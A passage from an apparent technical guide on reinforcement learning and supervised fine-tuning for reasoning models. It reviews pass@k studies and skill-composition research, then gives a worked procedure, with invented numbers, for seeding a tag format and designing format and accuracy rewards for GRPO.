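1. The model attempts some of the training questions, and a program marks its answers.
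2. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, identifies what went wrong in the failed attempts, such as skipped steps or unsupported assumptions.
3. From these failures, it writes a collection of instructions for reasoning in ways that would avoid or repair them.
4. It then solves new questions, following an instruction drawn at random from the collection each time.

The researchers used 8,000 such solutions for SFT and 10,000 questions for reinforcement learning. They tested Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on Knights and Knaves and on synthetic grade-school maths problems. Both benchmarks require little factual knowledge, so it is easier to attribute a gain to better reasoning.

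They compared Tailor with several other ways of making the examples:

| Source of the examples | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Solutions generated by a program | Whether correct but uniform reasoning is enough |
| Ordinary step-by-step solutions from the stronger model | Whether a good teacher is enough |
| Solutions showing Gandhi and colleagues' four habits | Whether a fixed set of habits is enough |
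| The four-habits set mixed with outputs from a model fine-tuned on it | Whether examples closer to the model's own style are enough |

Yao and colleagues report that Tailor's examples were more varied and of higher quality than the alternatives, and that models trained on them performed better after reinforcement learning. They averaged the logic-puzzle results over three random seeds, so a difference in those results is less likely to be due to chance than with a single run.

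Variety may not be the only reason for the improvement. Tailor's solutions also address each model's particular mistakes, so they might help even if they all used the same style. A set of equally varied solutions based on another model's mistakes would help separate the two explanations.

The last comparison in the table is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers present it as re-distillation but took the outputs from a model that had only gone through SFT. Chen and colleagues took theirs from a model that had finished reinforcement learning, and they attribute the examples' effectiveness to that training. Tailor's advantage over this mixture therefore doesn't show that varied examples are better than solutions from a model already trained with rewards. A developer without such a model can still use Tailor to prepare for the first reinforcement learning run.

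## Whether reinforcement learning ever goes beyond what the base model can sample

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning, like supervised training, can teach a model solutions it would not have found by itself. Under the strong version of the sampling limit, reinforcement learning only raises the probability of outputs the base model could already write. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They found that base models, given enough attempts, solved more problems than the same models did after reinforcement learning. Other researchers have since reported gains that persist over many attempts, and have used reinforcement learning to train models to combine skills in ways they could not before.

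### The pass@k test

Average accuracy barely distinguishes a model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts from one that never solves it, so Yue and colleagues used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k samples is correct.

Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises the first rate to 80% but lowers the second to 0.01%.

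| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model, pass@k | Trained model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 40% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
| 16 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 51% |

The trained model does much better than the base model with one attempt but worse with 16. Its score stays near 50% because it now almost never solves one of the two problems. When real curves cross like this, the trained model must have become worse at some problems. It may still have learned to solve others for the first time, because pass@k measures only the net result across all problems.

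To estimate pass@k, Yue and colleagues drew n samples per problem, counted the c correct ones, and computed

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. The fraction is the chance that k samples chosen from the n are all wrong. They set n to the largest k on each curve, between 128 and 1,024, so at the right-hand end a single correct sample is enough for a problem to count as solved.

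Most of the trained maths models came from Zeng and colleagues, who had applied GRPO directly to base models without a format reward. Each base model received the same prompt as its trained version, with no worked examples. The base models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical answers, but with enough samples they also produced correctly formatted ones.

The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every maths benchmark as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Tests on programming and on maths problems with images gave similar results.

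Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it as training went on:

| GRPO steps | Held-out competition problems, pass@1 | Pass@256 | MATH, pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 hardly changed. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 on the held-out problems rose by 3.2 points while pass@256 fell by 4.4. Five other reinforcement learning algorithms gave results similar to GRPO's. Adding a penalty for drifting from the base model left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

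The trained model's less random output explains only part of the drop in pass@k. When Yue and colleagues raised its sampling temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

They also published lists of the problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 questions and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed. That one could be due to a new ability or to chance.

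### Lucky guesses and familiar sentences

With hundreds of attempts, a model can reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Yue and colleagues tried to rule out lucky guesses. They removed the AIME questions that the base model could sometimes answer without reasoning, which left 18, and the curves still crossed. They then read the correct answers to the hardest remaining questions, which a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had solved seven of these, of which five had at least one sound solution and one was ambiguous. The trained model had solved six, four of them soundly. Guessing is also nearly impossible in programming, where the code has to pass a set of tests. Lucky guesses probably raise both curves at large k,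 but they don't explain why the curves cross.

The claim that every solution path already existed in the base model has weaker support. Yue and colleagues supported it with perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, averaged over its tokens. The trained model's responses had low perplexity under the base model, so they resembled the responses the base model was most likely to write.

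This test covered two problems, with 16 responses from each model. Perplexity also averages over tokens, so it can obscure a single decisive step. Suppose a 1,000-token solution contains one token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million. Compared with a token the model was certain to write, this token raises the solution's perplexity by only 1.4% but makes the solution a million times less likely. A trained model could therefore write in familiar sentences and still take a step that the base model would almost never take.

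### Fewer kinds of solution after reinforcement learning, more after SFT

Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, looked at the solutions themselves. They drew 256 samples per problem from each model and grouped those with similar wording, so that each group counted as one reasoning path. They then counted the correct and incorrect paths separately. The table gives the average counts per problem for 1.5-billion-parameter models on AIME 2024:

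| Model | Distinct correct paths | Distinct incorrect paths |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.4 | 88.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.3 | 46.1 |
| After SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 22.2 | 82.2 |
| After SFT, then reinforcement learning | 22.5 | 22.6 |

Reinforcement learning mostly removed wrong paths, which raises pass@1. When applied to the base model, it also removed some correct paths, which would explain why the base model does better at large k. SFT added many correct paths but left most of the wrong ones. Matsutani and colleagues think this is why SFT followed by reinforcement learning works so well. Similarly, Yue and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on R1's solutions had a much higher pass@k than its base model at every k they tested.

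At the level of single sentences, reinforcement learning made models rely more heavily on a few recurring steps, while SFT spread their reasoning across more steps.

These counts depend on wording, so two phrasings of one method can count as two paths. A model with more correct samples also has more chances to show different correct paths, which favours the more accurate SFT model. That bias can't explain why reinforcement learning reduced the base model's number of correct paths, because the training also made the model more accurate. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, since the models came from different developers who used different training data.

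### Reinforcement learning on unfinished base models

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* reports that reinforcement learning had a widening effect rather than a narrowing one. The researchers pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, with an unusually large share of maths, and saved copies along the way. They then trained the copies with reinforcement learning alone, SFT alone, or SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

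After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, the model solved about 2% of GSM8K's grade-school problems at the first attempt. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to about 18% and also raised pass@8 and pass@32 substantially, even though the untrained copies had eight worked examples in their prompts and the trained models had none. From 10 billion tokens of pretraining onwards, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as SFT followed by reinforcement learning, although it used no worked solutions.

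When reinforcement learning came after SFT, pass@1 rose but pass@32 fell slightly. The researchers suggest that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so reinforcement learning refined those solutions instead of finding others. They conclude that the narrowing reported elsewhere comes largely from the preceding SFT stage.

That can't fully explain the results of Yue and colleagues, whose maths models also had no SFT stage. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* has no results above k = 32, and a gain there is compatible with a loss at k = 256. The models also had different amounts of room to improve. Qwen2.5-7B started with a pass@256 of 96% on MATH, while an unfinished model fails many problems that it could soon learn. And if Qwen's pretraining text contained many questions joined to their answers, as Liu and colleagues suspect, its base model had already had something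 like SFT.

The early gains were also unreliable. On copies with 4 to 10 billion tokens of pretraining, some runs failed depending on the random seed, and the reported figures come from runs that succeeded. In one failed run, the model learned the layout but not how to solve the problems, and its reward on held-out questions levelled off at about 10%, all of it from a format reward of 0.1.

On the harder MATH problems, reinforcement learning alone stayed behind SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Increasing the model to four billion parameters raised its scores but not the gain from reinforcement learning. Mixing 10 billion more tokens of maths-heavy text into pretraining did raise that gain. So even where reinforcement learning widened what the model could do, the gain depended heavily on the pretraining data.

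### Longer training

Yue and colleagues trained for 450 steps and leave open whether scaling up the training could take a model beyond what its base model can sample. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues argue that prolonged reinforcement learning expands a model's reasoning boundaries. But Matsutani and colleagues point out that the ProRL run started from a model already fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Its results are therefore evidence about long training after supervised fine-tuning and can't show what reinforcement learning does to a base model.

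The last row of Matsutani and colleagues' table shows the model from *ProRL*. On AIME 2024, it kept the variety it had after SFT, with 22.5 distinct correct paths compared with 22.2 before RL. On AIME 2025, the count fell from 14.4 to 7.0, so long training did not reliably preserve variety. The starting model had already learned a lot about competition maths from R1, and gains might be easier to find on tasks it knew less well.

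Long runs can also break down. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a run whose programming scores dropped suddenly when the researchers extended it. In other cases, improvement stopped and the model abruptly drifted from its reference model. The researchers restored stability by clearing the optimiser's stored state and making the current model the new reference, as DeepSeek had done at regular intervals with R1-Zero.

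### Combining skills the model already has

A model can have two skills and still fail when a task needs both. If reinforcement learning teaches it to combine them, the result is arguably a new ability, even though the model already had both skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using made-up string transformations so that the model could not have learned the combinations in pretraining. After a fine-tuning stage, they used reinforcement learning on level 1 tasks, which use single functions, and level 2 tasks, which feed the output of one function into another. The tests included problems at level 8, far deeper than the training tasks. They conclude that models can acquire "genuinely new skills" by composing old ones.

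Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, got a different result with chains of arithmetic problems in which each answer feeds into the next. They replaced the digits with arbitrary symbols to make the task unfamiliar, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on worked solutions. When these solutions included chains of two problems, reinforcement learning taught the model to handle chains of three to five. When they covered only single problems, reinforcement learning on the same chains did not improve the model, although it could solve each part separately.

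Krishnamurthy and colleagues say this is in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues. The size of the first step may partly explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions, whereas the shortest chain in *Select and Improve* had three parts. A model that has never linked two problems may complete a chain of three too rarely to earn a reward.

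Other experiments suggest that the training tasks have to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two maths skills separately often scored above 69% on each but nearly always failed on problems that needed both. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. An eight-billion-parameter model scored 73.7%, against 46.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and models with 4, 14 and 30 billion parameters also improved. Models given ordinary reinforcement learning already solved at least 40% of the three-problem chains, so there were plenty of successes to reinforce.

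Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied this process using Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle from the earlier experiments. They represented each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved puzzles with more numbers than those in training and produced tree shapes they had not been trained on. They mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and some lopsided shapes remained difficult.

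*Select and Improve* also separates choosing a method from getting better at it. The arithmetic problems came in two kinds, one that suits working forwards and one that suits working backwards. Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned models on forward solutions, backward solutions or a random mixture, using problems with two to five steps. They then applied reinforcement learning and tested the models on problems with six to nine:

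| Methods in the SFT examples | After SFT | After reinforcement learning on short problems | After reinforcement learning on long problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The models that had seen only one method never learned the other. The model that had seen both learned within about 40 steps which one to use for each kind of problem. Most of its gain came from choosing between methods it already knew.

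But the models also got better at methods they already had. On problems that suit working backwards, the backward-only model's accuracy rose from 38.9% to 96.0% after training on long problems. Training on short ones didn't help, probably because the model already solved nearly all such short problems, so it had little to learn from them.

### A proof that rewards can teach backtracking

Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, prove that rewarding the final outcome can teach a model an entire strategy that is missing from a set of perfect examples. Their model walks through a graph looking for a target. W branches lead from a fork to W possible endpoints. Each branch contains K pairs of points, and L parallel connections join the two points in each pair.

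The model picks each connection based only on the one it has just used, and before training it picks at random. If it is retreating from a dead end and has just crossed back over one of the pairs, L connections lead forwards again and only one leads further back, so it continues its retreat with probability 1/(L + 1).

Wei and Kim compare two ways of training this model. SFT uses only the shortest paths to the endpoints, which never go backwards, so the model learns to move forwards reliably but its probability of retreating stays at 1/(L + 1). When it enters a wrong branch, it keeps turning round and going back to the dead end. Each additional pair of points multiplies the escape time by about L, and the total search time grows in proportion to W · L^K.

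Reinforcement learning gives the model one point for reaching the target and subtracts a penalty for every step. Some of the model's own samples enter wrong branches, and those that leave them quickly score better. The model therefore learns to go forwards until it reaches a dead end and then all the way back to the fork, so its search time grows only in proportion to W · K. In a simulation with 15 branches, 15 pairs per branch and 5 connections per pair, the average search fell to about 900 steps.

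This result depends on the penalty. Without it, a model that can continue indefinitely would eventually reach the target, so every sample would earn the same reward.

The strategy is new only as a whole, since each backward step had a reasonable probability from the start. Moves that the graph doesn't allow had probability zero and stayed there. In the simulated graph, an untrained model would retreat directly through all 15 pairs with probability (5/6 × 1/6)^15, or about one in seven trillion. In practice it would never sample the complete retreat, but it often samples pieces of it, and each piece shortens some of the searches.

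The proof also avoids the problem of tiny gradients. Wei and Kim use the exact expected gradient and keep only its sign, so every logit moves at the same speed however small its gradient is. With a finite number of samples and ordinary updates, a rare step would take much longer to learn.

The proof doesn't rule out teaching backtracking with SFT either. When Wei and Kim fine-tuned the original model on the trained model's searches, it also learned the efficient strategy, because those searches included backtracking.

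The assumption that backward steps are common at the start can fail in real models. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that its base models couldn't produce meaningful backtracking, which the researchers attribute to too little backtracking in the pretraining data. They expected this to severely inhibit reinforcement learning, so they first fine-tuned the models on solutions that included backtracking.

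### How the sampling distribution moves in steps

A model can end up far from its base even if it learns only from outputs it samples, because each update changes what it will sample next. Suppose a model gets each step of a calculation right with probability 0.5. It solves a four-step problem one time in 16, but a 20-step problem only about once in a million. Rewards on the four-step problems then raise its per-step accuracy to 0.95. If this carries over to longer problems, the model now solves 20-step problems 36% of the time, and reinforcement learning can train on them directly.

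In the backtracking proof, some updates depend on earlier ones. At first, a model facing backwards halfway along a branch may be returning from a dead end or may have just turned round by accident, so the reward can discourage it from retreating there. Once the model has learned not to turn round by accident, facing backwards nearly always means it has come from a dead end, and the reward begins to favour retreat.

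Whether such a model has gone beyond its base depends on what counts as new. The original model already had a nonzero chance of producing the 20-step solution, so in that sense the solution isn't new. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) tests instead whether previously unsolved problems become solvable with the same large number of samples. By that test the boundary has moved, because at 1,024 attempts the original model would solve the problem with probability 0.001 and the trained one almost certainly would. The trained model still uses the same method, but more reliably.

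The evidence supports the strong reading better for new methods than for new combinations of known steps. The models in *Select and Improve* did not acquire a method that was missing from their examples, and those in *OMEGA* rarely found a new strategy. For combinations, the strong reading goes too far. Yuan and colleagues, Park and colleagues, and Wei and Kim all describe cases in which reinforcement learning combined parts that the model could already produce into something larger. All of them used artificial tasks, chosen because the parts are easy to identify. The losses that Yue and colleagues measured are compatible with these results, because a model can learn new combinations while losing some of its less common solutions.

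### Why an arbitrary tag format is a harder case

These routes depend on parts of the new behavior that already earn reward. A model that can do four steps gets rewards on four-step problems, and a single backward step makes a search shorter. A tag format has no easier version like this, because half a tag doesn't make the answer more accurate. If the format reward covers only the complete layout, a partly correct layout earns no format reward.

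The developer can create intermediate steps by rewarding parts of the layout. Suppose, as before, that a model writes the opening tag in one output in a thousand and completes the layout in a tenth of those. A batch of 512 samples contains at least one complete layout with probability 0.05, but at least one opening tag with probability 0.40. In the one-logit model, making the opening tag common takes roughly 1,000 steps, compared with 10,000 for the complete layout. Once nearly every output has the opening tag, about one in ten will have the complete layout, and GRPO can easily reinforce it. The reward for the opening tag has to be smaller than the reward for the complete layout, or the model may learn to open a reasoning section and never close it.

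Partial rewards work only if the model sometimes writes part of the target format. Web pages and code contain many tags, so a base model may occasionally produce a common one. It will almost never produce a tag that the developer has just added to its vocabulary, like the summary tags in Yan and colleagues' experiment. The model may often write a heading such as "Solution:", and a reward could make that heading more common, but the heading contains no part of the tag and need not lead to it. A template or a few supervised examples can supply the whole tag without intermediate rewards.

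## A procedure for seeding a tag format before turning on the reward

A developer who supplies tags through a template or supervised examples has to know when the model writes them often enough for rewards to reinforce them. This section uses an example with invented numbers. A developer wants a base model to put its reasoning on maths questions between "working" tags and its final answer between "answer" tags. The model solves about 30% of the questions but hardly ever uses this layout. The developer spells the tags in ordinary characters because the model can copy these from a prompt more easily than new vocabulary tokens.

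### Write the checker first

The developer needs a program that decides whether an output has the right layout. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a page in the documentation of the open-source training library TRL, gives a short example inspired by DeepSeek's format reward. It compares the output with a text pattern: a think section, then an answer section, and nothing else. The pattern works as a demonstration, but copying it unchanged would cause trouble:

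| Output | Example pattern | What the developer wants |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on one line, then an answer | Pass | Pass |
| Reasoning on several lines, then an answer | Fail | Pass |
| Both sections empty | Pass | Fail |
| One reasoning section, two answer sections | Pass | Fail |

The second row fails because the pattern's wildcard matches any character except a line break. With this checker, a model that usually reasons over several lines would appear to have a format rate near zero, and a reward based on it would teach the model to write everything on one line.

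A better checker requires each of the four tags exactly once and in the right order, with some text in both sections. It also fails any output that reaches the length limit before the last tag. The developer should test it on a few handwritten outputs, including bad ones, before using it on the model's outputs.

The program that extracts the final answer needs the same care. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a test in which a model used up its 512 tokens on reasoning before reaching the answer. The grading program then took a number from the middle of the calculation instead, which made the model look broken. With a 2,048-token limit, thinking mode off, and a strict rule for finding the answer, the trained model scored 90.5% and the untrained one 89.5%. Verma recommends treating a missing answer as missing instead of guessing, and comparing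 answers by value, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as equal.

### Measure the format rate

The developer draws one sample for each of 300 questions, with no template and at the temperature planned for training. None of the samples has the right format. If the model produced the format with probability p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^300, which falls to 0.05 at p = 0.00994. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of samples.

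This range still includes rates at which most batches of 512 would contain no tagged output. Ruling out rates above 0.0001 would take about 30,000 samples.

Reading the model's probabilities takes less compute. For each question, the developer multiplies the probabilities of the opening tag's tokens at the start of the response, then averages the results over all questions. A correct layout has to begin with that tag, so this average is an upper limit on the format rate. The rest of this example assumes a format rate of 0.0001.

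### Try the cheapest aid first

The developer next tests three aids on the same 300 questions, starting with the one that takes the least work:

| Prompt | Correct layouts out of 300 | Format rate | Chance of at least one in a group of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0 | Below 1% | Below 0.15 |
| Instruction describing the tags | 6 | 2% | 0.28 |
| Instruction and prefilled opening tag | 45 | 15% | 0.93 |
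| Four worked examples | 120 | 40% | Nearly 1 |

A developer who can keep the instruction in the prompt permanently could start reinforcement learning at a 2% tag rate, because a batch of 32 groups would usually contain several tagged samples. The *Tutorial* from Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, also uses an instruction and puts a message showing the reasoning and answer tags before every training question.

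In this case, the finished model has to write the tags when given only a question. A prefill would leave the opening tag about as rare as before, so the developer uses the worked examples to generate data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

### Turn 8,000 samples into 960 training examples

The developer first sets aside the 300 test questions and a separate set for reinforcement learning. The model then answers 2,000 other questions four times each, with the worked examples in its prompt:

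- 2,000 questions × 4 samples = 8,000 outputs
- 40% have the right layout, which leaves 3,200
- 30% of those have the right answer, which leaves 960

If every sample had the same 12% chance of passing, the 960 outputs would cover only about 800 different questions. Models solve easy questions more often than hard ones, so the actual coverage would be lower and the examples would lean towards easy questions. Keeping at most two outputs per question reduces this imbalance but also shrinks the dataset.

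For fine-tuning, the developer pairs each output with only its question, as in the few-shot loop described earlier. The loss covers only the response, so the model isn't trained to write questions. Each response should end with the model's end-of-text token, because otherwise the base model may learn the layout but write another question after its answer. In batches of 16, two passes over 960 examples take 120 steps.

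A falling loss doesn't prove the model has learned the format. During SFT, the model predicts each token after the correct preceding ones, but in use it continues from its own text, including its mistakes. Verma reports a run in which the share of correctly predicted tokens rose from 75.4% to 93.3% over 313 steps, and still recommends checking outputs the model generates by itself.

The developer therefore repeats the first test on the 300 unseen questions, again with no examples in the prompt. This time 270 outputs have the right layout, which is a format rate of 90% with a 95% margin of error of about 3 points.

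### Check that the model can still solve problems

A high format rate can hide a damaged model. In the table, accuracy counts a right answer wherever it appears, so that missing tags don't lower the base model's score:

| Measure | Base model with worked examples | Good fine-tuned version | Damaged version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format rate | 40% | 90% | 99% |
| Pass@1 | 30% | 30% | 29% |
| Pass@64 | 75% | 72% | 36% |

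The damaged version uses the tags most reliably and loses only one point of average accuracy. But it gives nearly the same answer each time it tries a question, so 64 attempts solve few questions that one attempt doesn't. Many of its groups would contain only right answers or only wrong ones, so reinforcement learning would have little to compare.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests improving the supervised data before starting reinforcement learning if pass@64 is less than 1.5 times pass@1. The good version has a ratio of 2.4 and the damaged one has a ratio of 1.24. The rule doesn't work for strong models, because a ratio of 1.5 is impossible when pass@1 is above 67%. A low ratio also doesn't show whether fine-tuning caused the problem, so the comparison with the base model is more informative.

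The average score after SFT is a poor substitute for these checks, as *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) also warns.

The developer should also read several answers to the same question. If they all follow the same steps in the same words, stopping training earlier or using more varied examples may help. If the format is correct but the content is nonsense, that suggests a fault in the data, such as questions paired with the wrong solutions.

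### A medical model that used the same order

In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) used SFT as a "format warm start" for GRPO. They wanted Qwen3-14B-Base to reason between two working-out markers and then give its advice between solution tags, but it did not produce the markers reliably, so its outputs were hard to parse and score.

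The researchers split a set of heart-related questions evenly between SFT and reinforcement learning. A larger medical model wrote the reasoning for the SFT examples, and they computed the loss only on the response. They dropped examples longer than 90% of the maximum length, which also keeps the limit from cutting off any closing tags. They trained for two passes over the data in batches of 16, with a cap of 500 steps, or 8,000 examples counting repeats.

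GRPO then sampled six responses per question. The software began each response with the first working-out marker, so the model had to write only the other three markers. A judge model scored each answer against a list of medical criteria, such as whether it recommended calling emergency services. The most successful reward gave partial credit for the criteria an answer met, and somewhat more credit on questions with long lists of criteria.

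Accuracy on 500 unseen questions rose from 0.362 for the base model to 0.502 after both stages, a gain Ahmadi and colleagues credit to the whole pipeline. The study is an example of the method in use, but its main text gives no format rates and no GRPO run without the warm start, so readers can't tell from it how much the supervised stage contributed. The choice of reward clearly mattered, because two other ways of combining the criteria reached only 0.396 and 0.412. One of those also gave partial credit, so partial credit alone wasn't enough to reach 0.502.

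### Decide where a right answer counts

Suppose the grading program counts a right answer only inside the tags. Before seeding, a sample has a 0.0001 chance of using the tags and a 0.3 chance of being right, so it earns the reward with probability 0.0001 × 0.3 = 0.00003. Unsloth's *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Guide* advises waiting at least 300 steps for the reward to rise, and argues that patience is enough as long as success is possible. But at 16 samples per step, 300 steps produce 4,800 samples, and there is only a 13% chance that any of them earns the reward. Seeding raises the chance of using the tags to 0.9, so each sample earns the reward with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and about 1,300 of the 4,800 would earn it.

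The guide itself recommends fine-tuning before GRPO in a more advanced example, because GRPO otherwise tends to learn only the formatting.

If a right answer is rewarded wherever it appears in the output, the model earns the reward 30% of the time from the start, but it can improve at maths without ever using the tags. A grading program can allow this by accident. The one in Unsloth's tutorial takes the text after the last opening answer tag, or the whole output if there is no such tag. If the reward requires an exact match, an output of just "42" would therefore earn the full accuracy reward when 42 is the right answer, but an untagged solution that explains why the answer is 42 would earn none.

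### Added, gated and partial-credit rewards

The developer also has to decide how to combine the points for the answer and the layout. The table compares three versions:

- The **added reward** gives one point for a right answer anywhere and one for the complete layout.
- The **gated reward** gives one point only for a right answer in the complete layout.
- The **partial-credit reward** gives 0.05 for each of the four tags that appears exactly once, and one point for a right answer inside the answer tags.

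| Output | Added | Gated | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, complete layout | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Right answer, no tags | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, complete layout | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong answer, opening tag only | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Right answer, empty reasoning section, if the checker allows it | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The simplest option is to add a format reward to the accuracy reward. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* does this in its settings for an R1-Zero-style run. However, the model may learn the layout while its answers stay wrong. Verma describes this pattern, with the format reward at its maximum and accuracy at zero, as a common complaint.

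Reducing the weight of the format reward may not help under GRPO. If all 16 answers in a group are wrong and 14 of them use the layout, those 14 each get an advantage of 0.38 and the other two get −2.65. These values are the same whether the layout is worth 1 point or 0.1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which shrinks in proportion. So on questions the model never solves, a small format reward produces as large an update as a big one. TRL has a setting that turns this division off.

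Verma's remedy is to multiply the format and accuracy rewards instead of adding them, so the layout earns nothing without a right answer. This gated reward removes the incentive to format wrong answers, but the model then learns nothing from a group of 16 wrong answers. Gating helps when accuracy is flat because the model is collecting easy format points, but not when the model has no right answers to reinforce.

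Gating is also a poor choice before seeding, because right answers without tags get no reward. When 90% of samples use the tags, gating withholds the reward from only about one right answer in ten.

Partial credit is most useful when the model already writes some of the tags, but it lets an output earn points for tags alone. If the program gives points for every tag, the model can earn more by repeating them. Unsloth lists a reward function that prevents this by checking for exactly one of each tag. Repeated answer sections need a separate check, because a program that accepts any of several answers rewards the model for listing guesses.

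None of the three rewards prevents empty reasoning on its own. If the model can answer a question without reasoning, it gets the same reward when it leaves the reasoning section blank. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* adds a reward that penalizes very short reasoning but stops increasing at a minimum length, so it doesn't encourage ever longer reasoning. A model can still reach the minimum with filler, so the training questions should include some that it can't answer reliably without reasoning.

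For the model in this example, a sensible reward is one point for a right answer in the complete layout and 0.1 for the layout alone, with GRPO's division by the standard deviation turned off. TRL adds the results of separate reward functions, so the developer has to write one function that gives accuracy points only when the layout is complete. That function should also record the format rate, because the combined reward can rise while the format rate falls.

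### The format signal fades as it succeeds

At a format rate of 90%, all 16 samples in a group have the layout with probability 0.19. The other 81% of groups contain at least one output without it, so the format reward can still improve the model's formatting. At 99%, the probability rises to 0.85, and only 15% of groups provide any signal about the layout.

This is mostly good, since the updates then depend on whether the answers are right. But the last few formatting errors also disappear slowly. If the product needs more than 99% reliability, software can discard a badly formatted output and run the model again. If each attempt fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, two in a row would fail about once in 10,000 times.

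### Signs that seeding has failed

Some failures look like a slow start. Verma ran one job for 156 steps with a reward of exactly zero because the base model could not do the task at all. In another job, on the Countdown puzzle, a limit of 256 tokens cut off every output before it could earn a reward. Raising the limit to 1,024 reduced the share of unfinished outputs to about 3%, and the reward eventually reached 2.96 out of roughly 3. The developer should therefore read some outputs before changing the algorithm.

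| Sign | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Reward is zero from the first step | Faulty checker, unfinished outputs, or almost no successes | Test the checker, raise the length limit, then seed again or use easier questions |
| Tags appear with worked examples in the prompt but not without them | SFT kept the examples in the prompt, or was too short | Remove the examples from the training prompts, or train for longer |
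| Format rate is high but accuracy stays flat | No right answers to reinforce, or too much credit for layout | Check pass@16, then use easier questions or a gated reward |
| Reasoning sections become shorter or empty | The questions don't require working | Add harder questions and a minimum length |
| Pass@64 falls well below the base model's | SFT made the outputs too similar | Use an earlier version of the model or more varied examples |
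| Format rate falls during reinforcement learning | Outputs reach the length limit, or right answers count without tags | Raise the limit, or count answers only inside the tags |

TRL reports the share of samples in groups where every output received the same reward, and the share of outputs cut off by the length limit. The first figure rises both when every answer in a group is right and when every answer is wrong. Verma records the two cases separately, which shows whether the questions are too easy or too hard.

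Verma also recommends deciding before the run when to stop it, for example if the first few steps produce no reward and no group with mixed results. The average reward alone can mislead. Verma nearly cancelled one run on hard maths problems in which about 70% of the steps had zero reward. But on the steps where the samples differed, the average reward was 0.48, and the model was learning.
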